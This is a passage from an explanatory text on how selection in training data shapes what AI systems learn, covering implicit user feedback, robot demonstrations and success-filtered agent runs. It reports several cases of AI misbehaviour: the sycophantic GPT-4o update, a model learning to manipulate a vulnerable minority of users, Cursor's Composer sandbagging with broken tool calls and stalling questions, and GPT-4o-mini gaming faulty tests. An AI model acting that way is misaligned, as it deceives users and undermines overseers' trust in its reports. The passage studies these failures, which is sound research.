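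Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of answers already scored for helpfulness (HelpSteer), overall quality (UltraFeedback) or severity of harm (PKU-SafeRLHF). They converted the scores to "liked" or "disliked", simulated which answers users would copy, and trained on the copies alone. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each method's predictions explain.

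| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Stabilised doubly robust | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Best of the other methods tested | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Propensity weighting and the doubly robust methods were designed for explicit ratings. Here they had to treat uncopied answers as disliked, and weighting only changes how much a wrong label counts. ImplicitRM's lead is much smaller, at 0.03 to 0.05, over methods that allow for the possibility that users liked answers they didn't copy. One of those methods, SelectMix, had a lower average error than ImplicitRM on two of the three datasets.

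### What "unbiased" depends on

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct. This is a strong assumption, because the method has to estimate those probabilities itself.

Copies reveal only the product of L and A. A copy rate of 15% fits both L = 60%, A = 25% and L = 30%, A = 50%. If we start from the second pair, step 2 gives 18% as the share of uncopied answers that users liked. Adding these to the copied answers gives 15% + 0.85 × 18%, or 30%, which is the value of L we started with. Starting from the first pair returns 60% in the same way, and more data would not show which pair is correct. The likelihood also stays the same if the two networks swap roles. The result therefore depends on something else, such as the networks' starting values or a group of answers that users almost certainly liked.

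The derivation also assumes that, given the text of the prompt and answer, whether users like an answer doesn't affect how inclined they are to react to it. *CausalRM*, a related method for noisy user feedback, instead starts from the observation that people mostly give feedback on answers they feel strongly about. It corrects for this with propensity weighting, which gives more weight to feedback on answers that users seldom react to. As with the coats, this works only to the extent that the recorded data predict who will react.

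The simulated copies are an easier test of ImplicitRM than a real log would be. According to the paper, a simulated user was always inclined to act on a liked answer and had a 50% chance of being inclined to act on a disliked one. Wang and colleagues then hid or restored copies at random until a chosen share of the liked answers had one. Every liked answer therefore had the same chance of a copy. But they designed ImplicitRM for cases where this chance varies, because people often copy answers to factual questions and rarely copy open-ended conversation.

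They also used the reward models to train a chatbot. Its safety score on a set of adversarial requests was 0.84 with the naive reward model, 0.91 with the best alternative to ImplicitRM, and 0.93 with ImplicitRM. However, the test used annotators' ratings of harm in place of users' actual preferences, so the simulated users copied safe answers, whereas a real person who asks for malware presumably copies the answer that contains it.

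A service could check L by asking a random sample of users whether they liked an answer, much as Yahoo did with random songs. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* also recommends targeted interventions, because observational data can confuse preferences with other characteristics of the users. Another option is to use signals that don't require users to choose to give feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that mouse movements could greatly improve a reward model's accuracy, in a study with 695 pairs of responses, though this method can't cover people on phones.

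### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the problem to more than user feedback. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, and it also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases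 but had no evidence of a broad effect.

A small change in weighting can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose the primary reward model gives a blunt answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a model of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.7. If the ratings model has 30% of the weight in the total reward, the blunt answer scores higher, 0.65 to 0.63. At 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.64 to 0.60.

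OpenAI's usual tests before release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to a trial in which a small number of users liked it. That trial had the same weakness as the new reward, because OpenAI's trials also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. If agreeable answers attract more thumbs-ups, a more agreeable model will score well on both.

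This account is OpenAI's early assessment, and it includes no results from removing one change at a time. It also does not distinguish between two ways that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could have skewed the training. Users who enjoy agreement may rate responses more often than others, or most users may prefer agreement in the moment. Collecting ratings from every user would fix only the first problem.

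### Pleasing the users who approve

Evidence from another assistant, Anthropic's Claude, suggests that users' approval in the moment is part of the problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations for ones that might lead people to form false beliefs or to hand over their value judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

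In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-ups at a higher rate than the baseline. The rate was below the baseline for conversations with signs that someone's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. Some people sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", but a thumbs-up given when the draft arrived would not reflect that regret.

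The share of rated conversations with such risks also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues caution that the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. For example, suppose these risks appear in 5% of rated conversations with people who use the assistant for personal advice and 1% of those with everyone else. If the first group grows from 10% to 30% of those who give feedback, the overall share rises from 1.4% to 2.2% without any change in the assistant.

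A model that can tell users apart can learn to treat them differently. Suppose 98% of users approve of cautious advice 90% of the time and of encouragement to do something harmful 20% of the time, and these rates are reversed for the other 2%. A model that treats everyone alike can get at most 88.6% approval, by always being cautious. A model that recognises the 2% and encourages only them gets 90%. This gain of 1.4 percentage points would be hard to notice in the average approval rate.

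In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on conversations with simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one setting, users discussed temptations such as drugs or theft with a chatbot therapist, and a minority gave positive feedback when it encouraged them to give in. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. It did so even when these users' background descriptions did not say they were gullible.

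Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety data to the training mix improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In a booking task, however, the filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

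The experiments by Williams and colleagues show that a small minority of users who reward harmful answers can be enough for a model to learn to give them. The simulated users were designed to reward such answers, so the experiments do not measure how many real users would. In a real log, the minority may also give feedback more often than other users. If the 2% give it ten times as often, they supply 17% of all feedback.

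Paid annotators can make similar mistakes, but a model usually has no information about which annotator will judge its answer, so it can learn to exploit weaknesses that annotators share but not those particular to one annotator.

### Training on live use

MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* describes three years of work on role-play characters. Users press "regenerate" mostly at turning points in the story, such as a confession of love, because they want those moments to be perfect. A reward model that counted each press as a complaint would penalise the scenes people care about most. Long-term users also tended to reject a new model, even one MiniMax considered better, because a familiar character's voice had changed. The company therefore considered testing new models only on characters users had not met. For its latest model, data specialists gave the feedback during a stage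 called online preference learning.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, directly on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether users keep an edit is a less selective signal than a thumbs-up, because they make that choice as part of their work.

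Composer works by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. If the reward is 1 for a success, −1 for a failure and 0 for a discarded example, a broken call has a higher expected reward than a real attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. The rule for selecting examples was therefore acting as part of the reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

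Composer also learned to delay risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The number of edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. Meta's thumbs-up classifier had the opposite bias and undervalued clarifying questions. In both cases, the questions themselves drew little feedback. Training therefore discourages questions when the alternative would probably earn a thumbs-up, and encourages them when it would probably earn a penalty.

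Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each exploit works like a bug report. This holds for failures that users notice and react to. Composer now gets most of its feedback within an hour, but Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as tasks get longer, and each reaction to cover a complete piece of work. A user who gives up on the task and never comes back would leave no reaction.

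## What do submitted demonstrations leave out?

An operator who teaches a robot arm a task by steering it usually submits the runs that went well, and a curator may then remove the untidy ones. The robot learns from the remaining runs, often without any reward data from which to infer why the operator acted that way.

### Copying actions and inferring rewards

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. It minimises −Σ log π(a | s) over the recorded steps, which is the same loss as in outcome-conditioned learning except that the policy is not conditioned on the outcome.

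Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward that would explain the behaviour, then trains a policy to maximise it. Suppose a courier wants to be punctual but misjudges the traffic. Cloning copies the misjudgements, but a learner that correctly infers the wish to be punctual can look for better routes. Bareinboim and colleagues give conditions under which a policy learned this way consistently does better than the expert, provided something is known about the form of the reward.

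The two methods are vulnerable to different omissions. Cloning needs examples of what to do in every state the robot might reach. Inverse reinforcement learning also needs information about what else the demonstrator could have done, because a choice shows a preference only when compared with the alternatives.

### Recoveries that few people record

*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations. Only 3.68% of the episodes contained a recovery, in which the robot returns from a bad state to a familiar earlier one. Corrections, in which the robot continues from the bad state towards the goal, appeared in 16.58%.

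Some projects deliberately exclude episodes in which something goes wrong. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) discarded every episode that failed a quality check, so its training data contained no collisions or displaced objects. This suited the project's aim of testing its robot in conditions outside the training data. A robot trained on similar data for everyday use would have the same gap, but there it would be unwanted.

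Hu and colleagues train a robot on ordinary demonstrations, then let it attempt the task. When the robot seems about to fail, an operator takes over, moves it back to a familiar state and completes the current step, and the episode ends. Hu and colleagues then add the operator's segments and any runs the robot completed unaided to the training data for the next round of cloning.

Backing out is often easier to learn than the step itself, because the robot can return to any of many starting positions. If a robot completes a step half the time and can always return to try again, it has an 87.5% chance of completing the step within three attempts. This assumes the attempts are independent, and retrying doesn't help a robot that fails for the same reason every time.

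With five hours of data, Hu and colleagues' robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier project had reached 75% with about 89 hours of expert demonstrations. Sixty trials are too few to distinguish the two success rates, so the notable difference is the amount of data. The projects also used different robots and models, but when Hu and colleagues compared methods on their own robot, theirs needed at most half as much data as collecting more full demonstrations.

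A recovery temporarily undoes progress, so a filter that favours steady progress would probably remove it. Putting recoveries back need not take much data. *RESample* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 percentage points from adding no more than 20% extra samples.

Too little training can also limit a robot's performance. More training can reduce its mistakes, leaving it fewer to recover from. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, concluded that their 2025 model for a simulated household robot had needed more training, and they focused their 2026 work mainly on training it longer and more efficiently. On the 50 tasks that appeared in both years, with the same demonstrations, its average score rose from 0.260 to 0.371 out of 1. They also changed the model in other ways, so longer training may not explain the whole gain.

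### Adding failed attempts

Failed attempts are the other obvious thing to add back to the data. A failed run shows where things went wrong but not what would have worked, and cloning it teaches the robot to repeat the failure.

Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026) tested this in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* with a simulated arm that lifts a cube. Training on 50 successful demonstrations gave a success rate of 71.0%, and adding 50 failed ones gave 71.6%. They then gave each demonstration its own small learned code and trained the network to attend to different things in successes and failures. When the robot acts, it uses the code of a successful demonstration that started from a similar scene. This raised the rate to 77.8%, but using the codes without any failed demonstrations had raised it to 74.2%.

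The rate depended on which failures were added. It was 79.4% with the ten failures most similar to successes and 71.8% with the ten least similar, presumably because near misses show more precisely what separates success from failure. The evidence comes from one simple task and five training runs per condition, so the difference between 79.4% and 77.8% could easily be due to chance.

Training on labelled failures can make a policy worse. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FailPatch*, started from a policy that succeeded 49.5% of the time across four simulated tasks. They trained one version on both successful and failed runs, adding the run's outcome to the instruction for each step. When prompted for success, this version succeeded 40.75% of the time. A failed run can go well until its last few seconds, so labelling the whole run marks many good actions as failures. Labelling shorter stretches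 separately gave 46.0%, which fits this explanation but is still below the original policy's rate.

Yu and colleagues' method leaves the original policy unchanged and adds small modules that can adjust its actions. The modules are trained on successful demonstrations to learn how to act, and on failed runs to learn when an adjustment is needed. With 100 new runs per task, the success rate rose to 60.5%, compared with 55.75% for a standard reinforcement learning method that used 12,800.

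*Learning from Failure* (2026) uses models pretrained on human data to generate what a failed run lacks, which is better actions for the states where the robot failed. Average success on five tasks rose from 41.3% to 76.0% after one round of 20 new episodes, and to 85.3% after a second. With a different starting policy, success was 62.7% with demonstrations alone, 68.0% with the comparison method, RECAP, and 88.0% with the corrections. RECAP, from *π∗0.6* (2025), labels each action for the policy by whether its estimated advantage was high enough. This is a finer label than the success of a whole run, but it doesn't identify a good action when the one taken was poor.

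*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* recommends that future datasets record when a failure began, what caused it, how the robot tried to recover and how the attempt ended, none of which a yes-or-no label includes.

### Successes that a robot should not copy

A set of demonstrations can contain bad examples even if every one succeeded. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) describes people who pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. Their demonstrations are labeled successes because the method worked for them, but the spoon may slip from the grip of a robot that copies them.

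To find such cases, researchers trained a policy on all the demonstrations, then trained a classifier to distinguish its successful runs from its failed ones. Dropping the demonstrations that the classifier associated with failure raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points.

In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) estimate each demonstration's effect more directly. For every action in a set of test runs, they calculate how strongly each demonstration pushed the policy towards that action. They add up each demonstration's influence on actions in successful runs, subtract its influence on actions in failed runs, and remove the demonstrations with the lowest totals.

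In one test, a robot had to tuck a bin under another object. Demonstrators slid the bin in two thirds of the demonstrations and lifted it in the rest. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable, and the original policy failed every time. After curation, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. In another test, the robot had learned to associate a white background with pulling a book out horizontally, even with a second book on top. Curation raised its success rate from 44% to 84%. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, but the improvements are large.

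Nobody could have told from the demonstrations alone that sliding would stop working. One of the quality measures that Agia and colleagues tested gave the sliding demonstrations higher scores because they varied less. In the study's simulated tasks, the demonstrations that people rated most highly did not always produce the best policies.

How much to discard depends on the task. In one simulated task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance, while in another, removing almost any of them hurt performance. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) also ranks demonstrations by influence, and reports 86.7% success on real robots, compared with 56.7% for the best alternative. On the paper's banana-moving task, that alternative succeeded 20% of the time, which was worse than not filtering.

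These methods select for success in the test runs, so the choice of tests acts as part of the robot's reward. If nobody tests whether the robot frightens the cat, curation may well favour demonstrations of behaviour that frightens it.

### Options the demonstrator never had

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer, with some mistakes. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a standard formula for the probability that someone with reward r_θ picks option c:

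P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β r_θ(c′))

The sum runs over the choice set C, which contains every option the person could have picked, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. The learner uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about θ from observed choices. A demonstration records the chosen option c but usually not C, so the learner has to guess which other options were available.

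Suppose a courier in a van takes the 40-minute ring road. The only other route open to vans is a 50-minute country lane. A 30-minute short cut and a 20-minute tunnel are closed to vans, but the logbook does not mention this. The learner starts with two equally likely explanations. Either the courier loses one unit of reward for every ten minutes of driving, or the courier enjoys driving and gains one unit. With β = 1, the formula gives these results.

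| Routes the learner thinks were open | Belief that the courier wants to be quick |
|---|---|
| Ring road, lane (correct) | 73% |
| Ring road, lane, short cut, tunnel | 27% |
| Ring road, short cut, tunnel | 12% |

In the last row, the courier seems to have picked the slowest route available, so the learner infers the opposite of the truth. After three such days, it assigns a 99.8% probability to the courier enjoying long drives. The courier's choice was sensible and the log is accurate, but the log leaves out the closures.

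An option can also be missing because the person choosing didn't notice it. In Freedman and colleagues' example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts without seeing a cheaper, fuller packet in dull wrapping. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper prefers flashy packaging and fewer peanuts.

One study tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person could choose from, using simulated grids where the person demonstrates a path past lava. It measured regret, the reward the robot loses by learning from the wrong set of options instead of the right one. When the best path was unavailable to the person, mean regret was 0.228 if the robot's assumed set included all the real options and 2.059 if it missed some of them. The median was zero in both cases, so the higher mean reflects large losses in a few of the 24 trials. When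 the best path was available and the robot knew about it, the errors helped about as much as they hurt.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. The table shows the same pattern, since adding the lane raises the correct belief from 12% to 27%. But the advice would not help with the peanuts, where the mistake is assuming that the shopper had a second option.

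Behavioural cloning works better here while the closures last, because the ring road is the right route. When the tunnel opens, a cloned policy keeps taking the ring road because it copies the logged choices, and a policy trained on the wrongly inferred reward does so because that reward scores the tunnel lower. Comparisons avoid the problem if the person properly considers both options, because the log then contains the rejected option as well as the chosen one.

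### Knowledge that the record lacks

Demonstrators may also know things that the log does not contain. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice, although the ice is invisible. A self-driving car that learns from their driving does not have the forecast, so if it looks only at the current view of the road, it learns a mixture of fast and slow driving.

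A car that can use its recent history could detect ice from a skid, but its own past speed may mislead it. The drivers in the training data knew the forecast, so their fast driving is evidence of a dry road. When a cloned policy is driving, its speed is not evidence about the road, but the policy may still treat it as such and conclude that there can be no ice because the car is going fast.

Vuorio and colleagues illustrate this with five slot-machine arms. One special arm pays out three quarters of the time, and each of the others pays out a quarter of the time. An expert who knows which arm is special pulls it with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. The imitator doesn't have this information, so it picks its first arm at random and has a 20% chance of choosing the special one.

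Suppose the first pull pays nothing. A cloned policy with unlimited data updates its belief in the special arm θ using

p(θ) × P(result | arm, θ) × π_expert(arm | θ)

The probability that the pulled arm is the special one is proportional to 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.15. For each of the other four arms, it is proportional to 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.075. The probability the policy assigns to having found the special arm therefore rises from 20% to 33%, even though the arm did not pay. Including the second factor is the mistake, because the imitator chose the arm without the expert's information. Without that factor, the weights are 0.25 for the pulled arm and 0.75 for each other arm, and the probability correctly falls to 8%.

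In the simulations, the cloned policy tends to repeat its early choices, while the corrected policy gradually approaches the expert's behaviour. The error is largest when the expert acts very predictably and the results are noisy, because the choice then seems much more informative than the result. Collecting more demonstrations does not help, because the cloned policy has already learned them perfectly.

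One solution is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the imitator reaches. If no expert is available, Vuorio and colleagues let the imitator explore and learn how results depend on the hidden fact. They use what it learns to infer the hidden fact behind each demonstration, then train a policy that takes the inferred fact as an input. The method assumes that the hidden fact stays the same throughout an episode, so it would not cover a case where the ice melts halfway through the journey.

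### When selection carries information

The absence of certain behaviour from a log can also help a learner. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents only on fixed logs from simulated tasks. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the same rewards with the sign reversed. On many of the datasets the agents still did well, and some did better than agents trained with the true rewards.

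This happens partly because these algorithms are pessimistic about anything the log does not cover. Suppose runs should last ten steps, all the rewards are zero, and the experimenters stop a run whenever the robot falls over. A run that stops after three steps leaves seven without data, and a pessimistic algorithm assigns those steps a very low value. It therefore prefers actions that keep the robot upright, because they keep the run going. The agent has learned from the rule for ending runs some of what the rewards should have taught it.

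Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it is given, subject to staying within the data in the long run. If every way of staying within the data is good, the reward hardly matters. Such data would include demonstrations by a near-perfect expert, but can also include mediocre data, as long as bad runs end early.

The effect disappears in several situations:

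- In one set of tasks, every episode lasted 1,000 steps however well it went. With the wrong rewards, agents there mostly did no better than the policy that produced the log.
- When a log contains many different behaviours, there are good and bad ways of staying within it, and the agent needs an accurate reward to choose between them. A more varied dataset can therefore do harm if its rewards are poor.
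- Some algorithms are not pessimistic enough. Conservative Q-learning failed almost completely on one simulated walking task when it had the wrong rewards.
- The log may favour behaviour that the user does not want. Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward would then not produce the right behaviour.

People can also select data deliberately to instruct an agent. On a set of safety tasks, Li and colleagues deleted every step that incurred a safety cost and trained ordinary algorithms on the rest. Except on one group of tasks, the agents generally incurred low costs and performed about as well as specialised methods. This approach relies on the environment behaving as it did in the log. If someone knocks a robot trained this way into a dangerous state, it has no examples of how to get out.

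### A record of what journals accepted

Academic journals also select papers, and a model can learn from the record of their decisions. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained language models to read a short description of a research idea and predict which of four tiers of journal had published it. The best model for each of eight fields was right between 55.0% and 85.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

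In management research, the best model scored 59.2%. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6% by majority vote, excluding ties. Eleven leading general-purpose models from March 2026 averaged 31.1%. The publication record contains information that the experts could not easily apply and that general-purpose models did not learn from their ordinary training.

But the correct answer in this test was the journal's tier, so the model beat the experts at predicting which tier of journal published a paper. Gong and colleagues describe the tiers as a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not a measure of merit. They warn that models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought.

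Even the lowest tier contains only published papers, so it excludes ideas that every journal rejected or that were never submitted. The descriptions also left out methods and results, which the journals had seen. If journals tend to reject papers with disappointing results, the model may learn to give low ratings to good questions that happened to produce such results.

A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent ones, while the same model trained on newer papers scored 58.3%. The model trained on older papers put about 50% too many papers in the top tier, which Gong and colleagues attribute to journals having become more selective. They recommend regular retraining and propose using such models to fast-track or reject the clearest cases. The models' decisions would then help determine which papers enter the next round of training data.

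## What does a language model learn from agent runs filtered for success?

A language model agent that writes software works in steps, reading files, running commands and editing code. Each run is an episode, and developers can often use automated tests of the new code to decide whether it passes or fails. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers sample many runs, discard those that fail the tests and train a model to imitate the rest. This is success conditioning, where success means passing the tests.

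The method is popular because it is simple. It needs no value function or human demonstrations, and training on the kept runs is ordinary fine-tuning on text. The runs can come from the model being trained or from a stronger "teacher" model.

### How much difference the filter makes

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports a large effect. The project takes chains of up to five related code changes from public software projects and has a model, GLM-4.6, recreate them in order. GLM-4.6 itself, rather than a test suite, checks the agent's code by comparing it with what the human developers wrote and scoring the match from 0 to 1. The agent gets feedback and up to three rounds of revision, and the project discards runs that still score below 0.8. The table compares GLM-4.6 before training with two versions trained on its own runs.

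| Benchmark | Before training | Unfiltered runs | Filtered runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (software bugs) | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| DS-1000 (data-science code) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| τ²-bench (retail customer service) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

Filtering mainly prevented harm. The small gain over the original model came entirely from SciCode, and the average of the other four scores fell from 0.491 to 0.485.

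The harm from unfiltered runs is puzzling. In theory, a model should stay the same when it imitates a sample of its own runs in which every run was equally likely to be selected. *daVinci-Agency* attributes the harm to noise in the raw runs, but something else must have contributed. For example, the agent software that collected the runs differed from the software used in some of the tests, and the chains of tasks were unusually long.

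Failed runs did much less damage in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026). Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on a stronger model's attempts to fix software bugs. In the public collection they used, 61% of about 25,000 runs had failed, and rejection sampling would discard all the failed ones. They drew 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures from this collection and tested the trained models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs.

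| Training data | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0% |
| Failures only | 28.5% |
| Successes and failures | 28.5% |
| Successes only | 30.9% |
| Successes and failures, ignoring harmful steps in failures | 32.2% |
| Successes and failures, ignoring harmful steps in both | 29.4% |

Training on failed runs alone produced 90% of the improvement that training on successful runs did. The smaller model must therefore have learned mostly things that both kinds of run have in common, such as how to call the tools and find the relevant files.

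### Good steps in failures and bad steps in successes

Slinko and colleagues reviewed 20 runs by hand and classed at most 24% of the steps in failed runs as mistakes. Their method is meant to keep the other steps for training. A critic model, Claude 4 Sonnet, labels each step of a failed run, and the language model is not trained to produce the steps labeled harmful. It still reads those steps as context, so it can learn how the agent responded to a mistake without learning to make it.

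The critic also labelled the successful runs, without knowing which runs had succeeded. It marked 7.1% of steps in failed runs as harmful, and 4.1% in successful runs. These figures are probably too low. On 444 steps that people had labelled, the critic caught only 28% of the harmful ones, and 60% of its "harmful" labels were right. If these rates hold for the whole dataset, about 15% of steps in failed runs and 9% in successful runs were harmful. Rejection sampling trains the model on the harmful steps in successful runs as if they were good.

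Skipping harmful steps gained 1.3 percentage points over training on successes alone, little more than the average difference of 1.1 points between two models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Training on failures alone provides better evidence, because the researchers trained five models, and skipping harmful steps raised the average from 28.5% to 29.7%. The method also seems to have made the model more reliable without extending the range of bugs it could fix. Given seven attempts at each bug, it fixed 45.8% of them at least once, the same share as the model trained on successes alone.

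Also skipping the marked steps in successful runs gave a worse result. This could be due to chance or to the critic's false alarms, which are probably more common in successful runs because those contain fewer real mistakes.

### Filtering by behaviour

A filter can also check how the agent worked. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, taught an agent to improve small language models. They collected runs from stronger models on 281 such tasks and applied two filters. The outcome filter kept a run only if the small model measurably improved at its task. The behaviour filter removed runs that cheated or showed bad habits the researchers had noticed, such as trying one training recipe after another without looking at why the last one failed.

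The researchers then trained three versions of the same agent and scored each on 12 combinations of small model and benchmark. A score of 0 means the small model did not improve, and 100 means it matched its developer's own fine-tuned version.

| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 5.80 |
| Outcome only | 26.13 |
| Behaviour only | 30.66 |
| Both | 53.29 |

The filters seem to catch different problems. A careless run on an easy task can still improve the small model, and a careful run can fail if the task is hard. Using both filters leaves fewer runs than using either alone, so more data cannot explain the higher score. The size of the gap is uncertain because there are only 12 combinations. More than half of the gap comes from one benchmark, which tests whether models call software functions correctly.

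An outcome filter also changes the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of 1,000 easy tasks and 5% of 1,000 hard ones. The filter keeps 800 easy runs and 50 hard ones, so the hard tasks' share falls from half to 6%. Sampling more runs of the hard tasks raises their share, unless the agent never solves them.

Gao and colleagues use this effect to explain why their agent did poorly at improving models on AIME, a mathematics competition. Few runs on hard mathematics produced a measurable gain, so the outcome filter removed most of them. The comparison of filters doesn't support this explanation, though it is plausible. The agent trained with only the behaviour filter, which did not remove runs for lack of gains, also scored 0 on AIME, while the agent trained with only the outcome filter scored 4.12.

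### Giving a failed run a different task

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, recovers failed runs by changing the request. For example, an agent might compare seven suppliers and find that the best one is just above the customer's price limit. The run fails the original request, but it is a good demonstration of comparing seven suppliers. The method works in four steps:

1. A program or model classifies the failure and discards runs with serious errors, such as invented observations.
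2. It lists what the run actually achieved.
3. One language model writes a request that the run would satisfy, and a different model has to agree that it does.
4. A program turns the new request and the old run into a training example.

On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, Ding had 500 successful runs and 3,000 failed ones, and the two models accepted new requests for 71.5% of the failures. Adding these relabelled failures to the successful runs in training raised the success rate on unseen tasks by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points, depending on the model. On ToolBench, where agents call software services, the gain was 7.6 to 11.4 points. Models trained on the same failures with their original requests scored at least 12 points lower than models trained on the relabelled ones, so the extra volume of data does not explain the gains.

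Relabelling can make lucky outcomes look repeatable, as it does with hindsight experience replay (HER). The labels can also be wrong, though discarding serious errors and adding a second model cut the share of bad labels from 5.9% to 2.9%.

Even with a correct label, the run contains the reasoning that the agent wrote for the original request. In the example, the agent may have considered a price limit that the new request doesn't mention. Training then teaches the model to consider instructions it wasn't given, which is harmless for a price limit but not for every instruction.

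### Honest answers from a dishonest prompt

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), by the forum users ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, shows how much this can matter. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails that test, but a model can game it by adding a special case that returns the wrong answer for that input.

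The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to add special cases, and it added them in 28% of its answers. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining special cases. They then trained the model on the honest answers with the instruction removed.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model gamed the tests significantly more often than before, even though none of the programs in its training data did so. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, gaming fell.

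The reasoning before each program probably explains the difference. Among the honest answers, half had reasoning that mentioned the test cases, 32% had a stated intention to pass them, and 20% had a note that one of them was wrong. In some, the reasoning included the idea of adding a special case, but the model still wrote the correct program.

To see how this could work, suppose, with invented numbers, that the model thinks about passing the tests in 10% of its answers normally and in 60% under the instruction. It games the tests in 40% of the answers where it thinks about them and in 10% of the others. Under the instruction, it then games the tests in 28% of its answers, as in the experiment. After the filter removes those answers, thinking about the tests appears in 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.72, or 50%, of the rest. This is less than 60% but still far above the model's normal 10%. If training raises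 the normal rate to 50% and the model acts on such thoughts as often as before, gaming rises from 13% to 25%.

A perfect learner with unlimited data would also learn that the final program is always honest, so it would never game the tests. The result therefore depends on the model learning the reasoning faster than the honesty, which is plausible because the dataset had only 146 examples. Longer training might reverse the effect.

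The researchers also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Gaming increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already gamed the tests often. In those two models, the effect of more examples of honest programs may have outweighed that of the extra thinking about tests. In every model, removing the instruction led to more gaming than keeping it.

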